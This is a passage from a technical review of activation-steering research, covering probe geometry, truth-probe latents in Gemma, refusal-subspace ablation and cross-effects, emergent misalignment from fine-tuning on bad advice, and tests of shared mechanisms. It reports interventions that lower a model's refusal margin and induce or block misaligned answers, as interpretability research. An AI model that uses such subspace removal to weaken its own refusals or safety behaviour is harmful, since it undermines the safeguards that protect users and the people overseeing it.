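The simplest check is to compare a vector's length with the length of the activations it changes and with how much those activations normally vary. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports both comparisons for an intervention on merged models. The intervention moved activations by 1.5–3.6% of their length at depth 3 and by 5.3–14.3% at depth 25. The shift was 0.06 to 0.13 times the normal spread between prompts at depth 3, and at most 0.60 times that spread at depth 25.

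An overall spread can be misleading, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A shift of 5 is half a standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, but 50 standard deviations where it is 0.1. If Σ is the covariance matrix of natural activations, the size of the shift αv relative to their variation is

D = α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

D measures only the shift, so we also need to know where the steered activation ends up. We can compare its component along v with the range it takes on prompts where the model shows the behaviour without steering. If steering moves the component far outside that range, the result is poor evidence about how the model normally works.

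A point inside a loop of natural activations could pass these checks even though nothing natural is near it. A useful further check is therefore to compare the distance from each steered activation to the nearest natural ones with the usual distances between natural activations. Grant and colleagues made a similar comparison between whole sets of activations for three common interventions, including mean-difference patching. In each case, the distance between the changed and natural activations was greater than the natural baseline.

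Moving activations outside their natural range isn't always harmful; a shift in the null space, for example, doesn't undermine a claim about the output. Grant and colleagues suggest looking for units that become active only under the intervention, and testing the intervention in several contexts. In an extended version of their network, the same change gave class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. They caution that keeping activations closer to the natural range reduces the risk of unusual routes but doesn't eliminate it.

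### Reading a signal and producing it

Directions that track a behaviour often come from linear probes, which predict the behaviour from a score w·h, where w is a list of weights. Neuroscientists use similar classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe and colleagues (2014) showed that these classifiers' weights are easy to misread because the weights that best recover a signal can differ from the pattern the signal produces in the data.

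Suppose that s is the signal, n is unrelated noise, and the activation is

h = (s + n, 0.1n)

The weights w = (1, −10) recover the signal exactly, because (s + n) − 10 × 0.1n = s. The larger weight is on the second coordinate, which contains no signal and only cancels the noise. *Envelope reconstruction of speech and music highlights stronger tracking of speech* warns of the same problem in models that reconstruct sound from electrical brain activity. The pattern that s produces is a = (1, 0), because a change in s affects only the first coordinate. The cosine between w and a is 0.10, the same as for the least similar pair of refusal vectors in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

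*An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses Haufe and colleagues' conversion from weights to pattern:

a = Σw

In the example, if s and n each have variance 1, then Σ has rows (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.01), and Σw is (1, 0), as expected.

A difference in means estimates the pattern if the noise has the same average in both sets of prompts. A probe and a difference-in-means vector can therefore be nearly perpendicular even when both are accurate and concern the same signal, so a low cosine between them doesn't imply two mechanisms or an estimation error.

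The same distinction applies to steering. Suppose that later layers compute w·h and act on the result. Of all the vectors that raise w·h by a given amount, the shortest points along w, but the one with the smallest D points along Σw. In the example, adding (1, 0) raises w·h by 1 and has a D of 1. A vector along w with a length of only 0.10 raises it by the same amount but has a D of 1.4, so a short vector can be less natural than a longer one. Training that favours short vectors would therefore tend to find the direction w, while averaging would find the direction a.

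"The representation" can mean either the direction that the model writes or the one that it reads. Haufe and colleagues' conversion can't show that the model uses either direction, because showing this requires an intervention and the conversion relies only on correlations in the activations.

### Truth-probe latents and the model's answers

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made such interventions on a probe for truth. They told Gemma 2 9B to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to factual statements about topics such as cities or inventors. They then used an SAE with 16,384 latents to decompose the layer 20 activation just before the model answered.

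Tiwari and colleagues first considered probes trained by logistic regression, but these illustrate Haufe and colleagues' warning. Probes trained with four settings of the penalty on large weights all reached at least 98% accuracy on their training data, yet only about 4 of the 30 latents with the largest weights were the same with the strongest penalty as with none. Tiwari and colleagues therefore used a truth direction from earlier work, obtained by regressing activations on truth labels. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, that direction is closer to a pattern than to a set of reading weights.

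They ranked the latents in two ways. One ranking used |w·dᵢ|, the alignment between the probe w and the direction dᵢ that latent i adds to the activation. The other used the gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False" with respect to the latent's activity. The top 200 latents in the two rankings had only 22 in common, which is still more than the 2 or so expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how often the answer changed. As a baseline, they removed the whole probe direction.

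| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| Latents chosen by probe alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Latents high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Latents with the highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random latents | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the latents most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. It also took away more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain why fewer answers changed. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the changed answers weren't a sign of general damage.

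Tiwari and colleagues also compared the latents that were high in both rankings with equal numbers of latents that were high only in the probe ranking. The shared latents changed more answers in all five repetitions. The gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion than these results support, because the probe direction is itself causal. Even without gradients, the probe identifies effective latents when combined with their activity, fᵢ. Latent i contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's score, so its alignment w·dᵢ leaves out its activity. The evidence is therefore against judging a latent by its alignment alone. Gradients alone were no better, since the latents with the highest gradients changed fewer answers than any other group except the random latents.

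It is also unclear whether the effective latents concern truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%. The latents may just make the model more likely to answer "True", which it did for 710 of the statements with the latents intact. Testing them on questions with other answer words, such as "correct" and "incorrect", would help show whether they affect the model's judgement of a statement or only the probability of the word "True".

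## How well geometry predicts behavioural effect

Two studies from 2026 compared geometry with measured effects over many pairs of behaviours, and both found only a weak relation. A stronger relation could be useful even though some pairs of directions will break any rule that links angles to effects. If a vector usually had more effect on the behaviours whose vectors it resembles, researchers could use cosines to guess an intervention's side effects before running it.

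### Cosines and cross-effects for seven behaviours

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, computed difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours. They include refusal, hallucination, a preference for short-term reward and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj steered with the vector for behaviour i while the model answered two-choice questions about behaviour j. The effect is the change in the average probability of the answer that shows behaviour j:

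T(i→j) = Pⱼ(steered with vᵢ) − Pⱼ(unsteered)

Seven behaviours make 42 ordered pairs, and testing each pair at seven depths in four models gave 1,176 measurements. At each layer, all the vectors had the same length relative to the typical activation.

The rank correlation between the cosine of two vectors and T was 0.29, where 1 would mean that the pairs had the same order on both measures. Raj recalculated the correlation for all 5,040 ways of assigning the behaviour labels, and no other assignment gave one as high, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the relation is too weak to predict individual cases. If both quantities were normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.29 would mean that the cosine and the effect had the same sign in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

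When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, the correlation fell to 0.04. A cosine therefore gives a little information about whether steering one behaviour will increase or decrease another, and almost none about how much. The average size of the effect was 0.036 about 42% of the way through the model and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Many of these effects are so small that measurement noise may have weakened the correlation.

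A vector's direction matters for the behaviour it is meant to change. At 109 combinations of layer and strength that Raj had selected for steering, the vectors changed their target behaviour by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction. Random vectors of equal length changed it by about 0.001. Vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels also had an average effect near zero, although some came closer to the real vector's effect. The real vector outperformed at least 97.5% of the random vectors at 96% of the settings, but outperformed that share of the shuffled-label vectors at only 72%.

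### Overlap between refusal subspaces

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, represented each behaviour by a two-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction. Their main experiment covers five categories of request: harmful, deceptive, sexual, copyright-related and against platform policy. If the columns of Bᵢ and Bⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two of these subspaces, then

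overlap = ½ ‖BᵢᵀBⱼ‖²

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For two single directions, the corresponding measure is the squared cosine.

To measure effects, Sharma and colleagues removed one category's subspace from the activations and recorded the average change in a refusal margin on requests from another category:

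margin = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

Five categories make 20 ordered pairs, and they tested each pair at 12 layers.

| Measurements | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raj, cosine and effect, four models | 1,176 | 0.29 |
| Raj, sizes only, four models | 1,176 | 0.04 |
| Sharma and colleagues, overlap and size of effect, Llama 3 8B | 240 | 0.46 |
| The same, Mistral 7B | 240 | 0.31 |
| The same, Gemma 2 9B | 240 | 0.16 |

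In larger models, the ordinary correlation was about 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 for Gemma 3 27B. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a different pattern. Sharma and colleagues conclude that overlap identifies pairs of behaviours that can affect each other but is a poor predictor of how strong the effect will be.

Their detailed results for Gemma 2 9B at one late layer cast doubt on even the first half of that conclusion.

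| Categories A and B | Overlap | Change in B's margin when A is removed | Change in A's margin when B is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, sexual | 0.69 | −7.55 | +1.03 |
| Deceptive, against policy | 0.53 | −7.86 | −7.82 |
| Against policy, harmful | 0.22 | −6.71 | −0.21 |
| Deceptive, harmful | 0.09 | −6.99 | −0.31 |
| Harmful, sexual | 0.06 | −0.34 | +1.31 |

Removing the "deceptive" subspace lowered the margin by about 7 whether its overlap with the other category was 0.69 or 0.09. Across all 25 combinations at this layer, including each category's effect on itself, which subspace was removed accounts for 99% of the variance in the effect. The category of the test requests hardly matters, so its overlap with the removed subspace can't matter much.

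The design of the experiment may explain this. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to the activation, hⱼ a typical activation for category j, and Pᵢ the projection onto subspace i. Removing the subspace then changes the margin by about

−g·(Pᵢhⱼ)

All five categories use the same margin, so g is probably similar for all of them. If the activations are also similar, the effect depends only on i. The experiment may therefore have measured how five subspaces affect one behaviour, refusal, rather than how five behaviours affect each other.

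A second experiment, on sycophancy about five subjects, used the same design and gave similar results. In Gemma, the subspaces for maths and science had an overlap of 0.84. Removing the maths subspace changed the science margin by −3.15, but removing the science subspace changed the maths margin by only +0.25.

The overlap figures have two further problems. First, they don't describe the subspaces that produced the effects, because Sharma and colleagues excluded the components most correlated with the margin when calculating overlap but included them in the subspaces they removed from the activations. Second, the estimates are noisy. When Sharma and colleagues recomputed the subspaces from resampled data, the average overlap between estimates for the same category was 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral, compared with 0.31 between different categories in both models. These differences are so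 small that noise alone could hide a stronger relation.

As a control, Sharma and colleagues removed random two-dimensional subspaces, and the effects were 147 to 319 times smaller on average. This is a weak control, because a random plane in a space with about 4,000 dimensions contains only about 0.05% of an activation's squared length.

### Why a cosine can't capture an asymmetric effect

Removing the "against policy" subspace had 32 times as large an effect on harmful requests as the reverse. Cosine similarity cannot predict this difference because it is the same in both directions (u·v = v·u).

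Effects have no such symmetry. If gⱼ is the gradient of the score for behaviour j, steering with vᵢ at a small strength α changes that score by

α gⱼ·vᵢ

and steering with vⱼ changes the score for behaviour i by α gᵢ·vⱼ. These products involve different vectors. For example, let

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), g₁ = (1, −0.75), g₂ = (1, 0.5)

The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 0.6. At a strength of 1, v₁ raises both scores by 1, while v₂ raises only the second by 1, since its effect on the first is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The cosine, the subspace overlap and the G-weighted cosine are all symmetric, so none of them can capture this difference.

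A symmetric measure can at best predict the average of the two effects in each pair. In Gemma's results at that late layer, differences between the two directions of a pair account for 59% of the variance in the size of the effects. Any symmetric measure can therefore explain at most the remaining 41%, so its correlation with the effects can't exceed √0.41, or 0.64. The published overlaps have a correlation of 0.29, so asymmetry explains only part of their poor performance.

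Sharma and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in how closely each subspace aligns with the directions most correlated with the refusal margin, measured as an angle. Each subspace has its own angle, whereas an overlap is shared by two subspaces, so the angle could in principle explain why one category has more influence than another. The data support this explanation only weakly. In Gemma, the "deceptive" subspace is 75 degrees from those directions but has the second-largest effects, while the "copyright" subspace has the smallest angle, 37 degrees, and effects less than half as large. In Mistral, the category with the smallest angle changes the margins by less than 0.6, while two others change them by more than 14. In an appendix on the larger models, the researchers even report that bigger angles went with bigger effects in several of them.

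Sharma and colleagues also describe the influential categories as upstream control points. That goes beyond the evidence, because a subspace could contribute more to the common margin without being upstream of anything.

A measure that includes the gradient of the output can avoid the symmetry problem. Nadaf calculated one for fine-tuning, using the direction u of the first weight update and a misalignment score M, which compares the log-probabilities of a misaligned answer and an aligned one:

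R = ∇M·u

Across groups of prompts, the correlation between R and the later change in M was between 0.77 and 0.80, and the relation held for up to 375 training steps. These correlations aren't directly comparable with those above, because they compare prompts under the same training rather than pairs of behaviours. Much of the correlation also reflects how easily each prompt's score moves under any training. R for insecure code and R for the same code presented as teaching material had a correlation of 0.99 across prompts.

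Geometry may also help predict when an intervention will have an effect. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* set aside the direction of the token the model was about to predict, then disturbed groups of the remaining directions. Disturbing the group along which activations varied most changed the text immediately, while disturbing the next most variable group changed it several tokens later.

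### Similar effects from different prompts and training methods

A low cosine between two vectors seems to be weak evidence that their effects differ. Braun used seven types of prompt to build vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The prompts varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors from the seven types had similar average effects, even though some cosines between them were as low as 0.07.

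Sampling error can't explain the low cosines, because with 200 or more training pairs, vectors from separate samples of the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99. Braun recorded activations at the answer token if the prompt included the answer and just before it otherwise, which accounts for some of the difference.

Many pairs of prompt types had effects that correlated above 0.8 across datasets. Knowing the behaviour was therefore more useful than knowing the prompt type for predicting how well a vector would work. The cosines were still somewhat informative, since the prompt types that combined several elements had both the most similar vectors and the most similar effects.

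Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, prompted a model to show a trait, then trained one vector to make the resulting responses likely and another to reproduce the activations behind them. They measured how strongly each vector produced evil, sycophancy and hallucination at an equal level of coherence. The first and second vectors scored 73 and 79 out of 100 in Llama 3.2 3B, 88 and 89 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 70 and 72 in Qwen2.5 7B. A difference-in-means vector scored 46, 50 and 75 in the same three models, so the choice of method made a large difference in the Llama models but not in Qwen.

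Instead of comparing the vectors' angles, Heyman and Vandeputte compared the changes they caused with the change caused by prompting:

relative error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_vector‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

Leaving the model unsteered gives an error of 1. At the steered layer, single-layer vectors had errors above 1, so steering moved the activations further from the prompted ones. In later layers the error fell below 1.

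A large error doesn't imply a large angle between the vector's change and the prompt's. If the vector's change is r times as long as the prompt's and the cosine between them is c, the error is √(1 + r² − 2rc). A change in the same direction but 2.5 times as long therefore has an error of 1.5. Error can also arise because prompting changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, while a fixed vector changes them all equally. These results are evidence that steering and prompting can produce the same trait through different activations, but not that their directions are nearly perpendicular.

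It's also unclear whether copying the prompted activations more closely makes steering more effective. Heyman and Vandeputte found that it did for the three traits, including when they let the strength of a single-layer vector vary between tokens. They found the opposite for instructions about answer format. Four models followed 22% to 48% of these instructions when steered with variable-strength vectors trained to match activations, compared with 55% to 66% when the vectors were trained only to make the right responses likely.

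### Agreement among the training differences

Geometry was more informative when Braun used it to predict which behaviours would be easy to steer. To measure how well the training pairs' activation differences agreed, Braun averaged the cosine between each pair's difference, Δᵢ, and the difference-in-means vector, s.

Of the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer samples on which steering pushed the answer the wrong way. Both relations were statistically significant. Braun measured steering on questions not used to build the vectors, so agreement predicted the effects on new samples.

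Disagreement also makes s shorter, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. If every Δᵢ has length ℓ, then

average cosine = ‖s‖ / ℓ

In the most steerable datasets, the differences for individual training pairs were about twice as long as the steering vector s, so their average cosine with s was roughly 0.5. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below 0.25. Even for behaviours that are easy to steer, then, the difference for a typical training pair points about 60 degrees away from s.

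Steering was also more reliable when the two sets of training activations were better separated along s, as measured by the distance between their averages relative to their spread. Other directions could separate the two sets almost completely, even in datasets that were hard to steer. As with the truth probes, being able to read a behaviour from the activations doesn't guarantee an effective vector for producing it.

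High agreement doesn't seem to cause reliable steering, though. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more, but steering still pushed 29% to 43% of test samples the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. A likely reason is that an instruction repeated in every pair adds the same component to every difference, whether or not that component helps steering. Braun suggests that agreement and reliable steering may both result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. If so, agreement may be useful for comparing behaviours but not for choosing between prompt types. The evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions.

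### One subspace with different effects

Nadaf found that removing the same subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct could have substantially different effects depending on where it was removed, so geometry alone did not determine the effect. Before any fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf looked for a subspace for the kind of speaker the model is portraying. The model read identical responses after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, and the differences in activations defined the subspace.

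After fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, this fell to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%.

Nadaf then removed the same subspace from the weight gradient instead, so that training couldn't change the weights in ways that write directly into it. This had almost no effect. 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The two experiments trained different parts of the model, so each result can be compared only with its own control.

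Removing a subspace from the activations deletes everything in it, whichever weights produced it, while restricting the gradient blocks only new direct contributions. The original weights can still write into the subspace, and training can add a vector perpendicular to it that later layers convert into a component inside it, as seems to have happened with the rank-1 adapter of Soligo and colleagues. Nadaf's experiment doesn't show whether its training did this too.

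Timing also matters, since removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by only 36%. The sign of an intervention can matter even more. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to subtracting a fixed vector, which pushes the component below zero so that training compensates, whereas a projection only sets it to zero.

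The projection that produced the fall to 0.0% also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score for giving that advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf derived that score from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two aren't independent. The projection may have blocked misalignment in particular, or it may have stopped the model from learning to portray any bad adviser.

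The random control is also weak because it matched the subspace's number of dimensions but not its share of the activation, which is probably much smaller for a random subspace. Nadaf did rule out one form of general damage, the removal of a direction associated with the model's role as an assistant. The subspace overlaps with that direction, but misalignment remained at 0.0% when Nadaf excluded the direction from the projection.

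All of Nadaf's own measurements come from one model. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt also ran the activation projection during fine-tuning at two other model sizes, and that misalignment fell at both.

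## Testing the explanations and wording the claim

The angle between two vectors predicts their effects too poorly to show whether they work in the same way. So someone who finds that two nearly perpendicular vectors, u and v, have the same effect needs further interventions to explain why. The tests that take the least work come first, because they can show that there is nothing to explain.

### Is the effect specific to these vectors?

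The natural first test is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer. If they also produce the behaviour, u and v have no special connection to it.

Random vectors can have sizeable effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on steering the events in stories. A random direction lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 points at twice that strength. Compared with the random direction at the lower strength, steering towards social events raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes were +17.1 and −24.4 points. The choice of baseline therefore changes which intervention looks stronger, and a different random direction could have raised the rate instead of lowering it.

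Using many random vectors makes it less likely that a steering vector will beat them all by chance. A steering vector no better than a random one would still beat all N random vectors with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 50% for one random vector, 17% for five and 5% for 20. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 20 when steering models that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. In one model, all three chosen steering vectors had effects within or near the range produced by the random vectors.

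Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat, since difference-in-means vectors tend to change the output more than random ones do, whatever effect the difference-in-means vectors are meant to have. A stricter control is a vector computed in the same way from an unrelated contrast.

Two-choice questions need a control with the labels reversed, because a vector can push the model towards an answer's label instead of its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an average standardised effect of 4.94 with the original labels and 0.00 with the labels reversed. If a vector pushes with strength m towards the meaning and l towards the label, its effect is m + l in the original format and m − l in the reversed one. On this simple model, an average of zero means the two pushes are equally strong on average. Two vectors that both favour the answer "B" would appear to share an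 effect on every trait for which B is the relevant answer.

### Strengths, mixtures and side effects

Comparing u and v at several strengths below the ceiling can reveal differences that a single high strength hides. Braun, for example, used seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Very high strengths can also change what a vector does. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), a vector applied at high strength reversed a model's decision in 78–99% of test conditions, compared with 10–30% for a random direction of the same length. But the vector was pushing the model towards a particular answer token. Balancing the labels cancelled out these pushes, so the vector appeared to have no effect.

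Suppose u and v both act through one internal quantity, which a unit of u raises by a and a unit of v raises by b. The rate of the behaviour is then f(aα) under u and f(bα) under v, with the same function f. The two curves have the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of α, with one shifted sideways. Clearly different shapes are evidence against a single quantity.

A mixture gives a sharper test. Find the strengths α_u and α_v at which each vector produces the behaviour half of the time, then add half of each:

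½α_u u + ½α_v v

If both interventions act through one quantity, each supplies half of what is needed, and the behaviour should still appear half of the time. If they act through separate mechanisms with separate thresholds, neither mechanism receives enough. For example, if a model starts at (0, 0) and refuses when either h₁ or h₂ exceeds 5, adding 6 to one coordinate will make it refuse, but adding 3 to each will not. The averaged code vectors failed until Goldman-Wetzler restored their length, so the test is worth repeating with the mixture rescaled.

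Two vectors that match on the main score may differ on others. A reader who replicated *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* tested two components of its steering vector. Both components lowered the model's agreeableness score by similar amounts, from 77 to 68 and 70. One also raised its power-seeking score from 19 to 42, while the other lowered it to 13. A random vector raised that score to 24, so the drop to 13 could be noise, but the rise to 42 is harder to explain that way. For refusals, the reason the model gives and its accuracy on unrelated questions are useful additional measures.

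### Following the vectors through the model

The next test compares the changes that u and v cause at each later layer. The raw changes can mislead, because the residual stream carries u and v along with everything that later layers write in response. Subtracting the vector leaves only the response:

W(v) = Δ(v) − αv

The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, −1/3, 0) are perpendicular. If a later layer adds five times the first coordinate to the third, the full changes become (1, 3, 5) and (1, −1/3, 5), with a cosine of 0.83. The layer's responses are both (0, 0, 5), so their cosine is 1. Responses that agree from the first layer onwards suggest that the model ignores the differences between the vectors, while agreement that develops later suggests that their effects merge. The test can't distinguish these cases if the effects merge in the first layer. It also needs pairs of unrelated vectors as a baseline.

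In a removal test, researchers steer with u while removing v from the activations at every later layer, to see whether the effect of u depends on v. If the behaviour disappears, later layers may have been writing along v in response to u. The removal itself could also have damaged the model's answers, which researchers can check by removing v from the unsteered model. If the behaviour persists, the effects of u and v could still merge along some third direction.

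Circuit swaps test the route more directly, with an unrelated behaviour's circuit as a control. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and concluded that circuit evidence does not survive reasonable variation in them. A swap is therefore more convincing if it works with circuits extracted under several settings.

Finally, researchers can look for u and v in runs without steering. If the model uses a direction, the activations' component along it should differ between runs that show the behaviour and runs that don't.

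### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations, though few are strict.

| Test | Later layers ignore the differences | Effects merge later | Score hides different effects | Separate mechanisms | Abnormal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Curves over several strengths | Same shape | Usually the same shape | Often differ below the ceiling | Can differ | Can differ |
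| Half of each vector together | Works | Works if they merge before the decision | Unclear | Mostly fails | Unclear |
| Side effects and wording | Same | Similar | Different | Can differ | Often unusual |
| Cosine of the responses W | High from the start | Low, then high | Stays lower | Low until near the output | Unclear |
| Steering with u, removing v | Usually works | May fail | Unclear | Works | Usually works |
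| Circuit swap | Works | Works for later layers only | May preserve the score but not the side effects | Fails | Fails with a normal vector's circuit, unless the routes merge |
| Presence in unsteered runs | Shared part present | Merged change present | Unclear | Both present | Absent, or unrelated to the behaviour |

Several results fit more than one explanation. If steering still works after v is removed, all five remain possible. A successful mixture fits ignored differences, merging effects, and two independent detectors whose outputs the model adds together. A vector that takes an abnormal route might pass every test except the last, because that route can join a normal one. More than one explanation can also be true at once, as when two refusal vectors share most of their effect but lead the model to give different reasons for refusing.

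If there is time for only two tests, the responses W and the unsteered runs are probably the best choice. The responses help distinguish between ignored differences, merging effects and separate mechanisms, and the unsteered runs help identify abnormal routes.

### Reported and actual risk-taking

An experiment on risk-taking shows why it matters whether researchers remove a direction from the steering vector or from the activations. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, published in October 2026, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon. They measured self-reports with two questionnaires, one on personality and one on risky activities.

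They built vectors by nine methods, which fall into four families:

- instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular task
- the model's own choices in a task
- descriptions of people who seek or avoid risk
- general personality profiles that never mention risk

They added each vector and its negative at the same strength, and took the difference between the two results as the effect. They divided this effect by the standard deviation of the effects of eight random directions in each model. An effect counted only if it was at least 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect. This threshold matches the 1% cut-off of a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, a sensible choice when the standard deviation is estimated from eight directions.

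Vectors from the model's own choices had a median effect of 42.1 units on behaviour but only 1.8 on self-reports. Vectors from descriptions of risk-taking people showed the reverse, with 0.7 on behaviour and 6.6 on self-reports, as did vectors from personality profiles, with 0.4 and 8.9. Only vectors from the task instructions moved both. So a vector can make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without making it take more risks.

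Even among the vectors that changed behaviour, those built from choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect in the other. The task instructions seem to have worked largely through cues about quantity, such as "as many cards as possible". When the researchers removed 12 directions for quantity cues, task wording and answer format from these vectors, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. This figure may understate the vectors' connection to risk, because a model takes risks in this task by choosing more cards.

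Vectors that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to vectors that changed self-reports. Removing one group's directions from the other group's vectors left 92% to 102% of the effect. The two families of vectors that changed behaviour were also largely separate from each other, so different directions had a similar effect.

The researchers then removed another family's directions in two ways. In one, they subtracted the directions from the steering vector before adding it, which tests whether the vectors overlap. In the other, they subtracted them from the activations at every layer and token while steering. This also removes whatever later layers write along those directions, so it tests whether the effect depends on them during the computation. The table shows how much of the effect remained after removing the directions of other families that shift the same outcome.

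| Steering vector | Outcome | Removed from the vector | Removed from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Behaviour | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices | Behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | Self-report | 72% | 38% |
| Personality profiles | Self-report | 76% | 32% |

The vector built from the model's own choices hardly overlaps with the task instructions, but most of its effect (61%) depends on directions that they span. Merging in later layers would explain this. The interval for the 61% is wide, from 34% to 87%, so the evidence is weaker for the task instructions.

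Removing directions from the activations also deletes components that were present without steering, which the model may need to answer at all. In a further test on self-reports, Kocielnik and colleagues removed the 12 directions for wording, quantities and answer format from the activations. Steering stopped working, with a median of −11% of its effect remaining, whereas removing random subspaces of the same dimension left 99%. But removing the 12 directions also changed the unsteered answers, so the interventions' shared dependence on them could come from the machinery for producing a numerical answer rather than from a shared representation of risk. The comparison with random subspaces can't rule this out, because 12 random dimensions contain on average only about 0.3% of an activation's squared length.

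*Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* suggests a closer link between self-reports and behaviour, which may share the same mechanisms. It describes vectors trained to make a model choose risky options, and finds that steering works at roughly the same layers for questions about the behaviour and about the model's awareness of it. Two separate mechanisms could easily occupy the same layers, though, so a removal test would be more informative.

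### Can several explanations be correct?

More than one explanation may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the valid explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 sub-networks that gave the right answers on their own. Each sub-network's neurons could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

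They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could implement their steps. They tested each match by activation patching, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations. With five neurons per hidden layer, the median was 910,000 explanations by the first method and 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but usually left more than one.

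Part of this variety arises because the explanations can only use logic gates. A neuron that adds its two inputs has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible inputs. With a cut-off between 0 and 1 it computes OR, and with a cut-off between 1 and 2 it computes AND, though addition describes it better than either. Some of the variety also comes from counting sub-networks as different even if they differ in only one connection. The perfect matches for one algorithm in several places are harder to explain away, and they are the closest parallel to two steering vectors with the same effect.

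Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about this kind of matching. Researchers often look for an algorithm's variables in combinations of neurons, using an invertible map from activations to variables. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the same task, even if the network computes nothing resembling the algorithm. The two main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every output can be reached from some activation at each layer. A complex enough map can then identify the input from the activation and select another activation that gives the required output.

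Their experiments used the same name-prediction task as Makelov and colleagues, and went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't solve it. With complex maps, language models with random weights matched a simple algorithm on 100% of the tests. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. The complex maps failed on sentences with names that weren't in their training data, so testing on new cases can expose some of these false matches.

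A steering vector is much more restricted than an arbitrary map, so the theorem doesn't imply that any vector can pass as a representation of anything. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps can imitate a causal variable by linking unrelated features. In one of its tests, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about whether this lack of uniqueness is a problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. It takes the pluralist view that several explanations can be valid because they describe different levels or serve different purposes. Pluralism doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who held the purpose and the type of explanation fixed so that the remaining explanations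 would conflict. Their own pragmatic reply is that uniqueness may not matter if the explanations are equally good for prediction and control.

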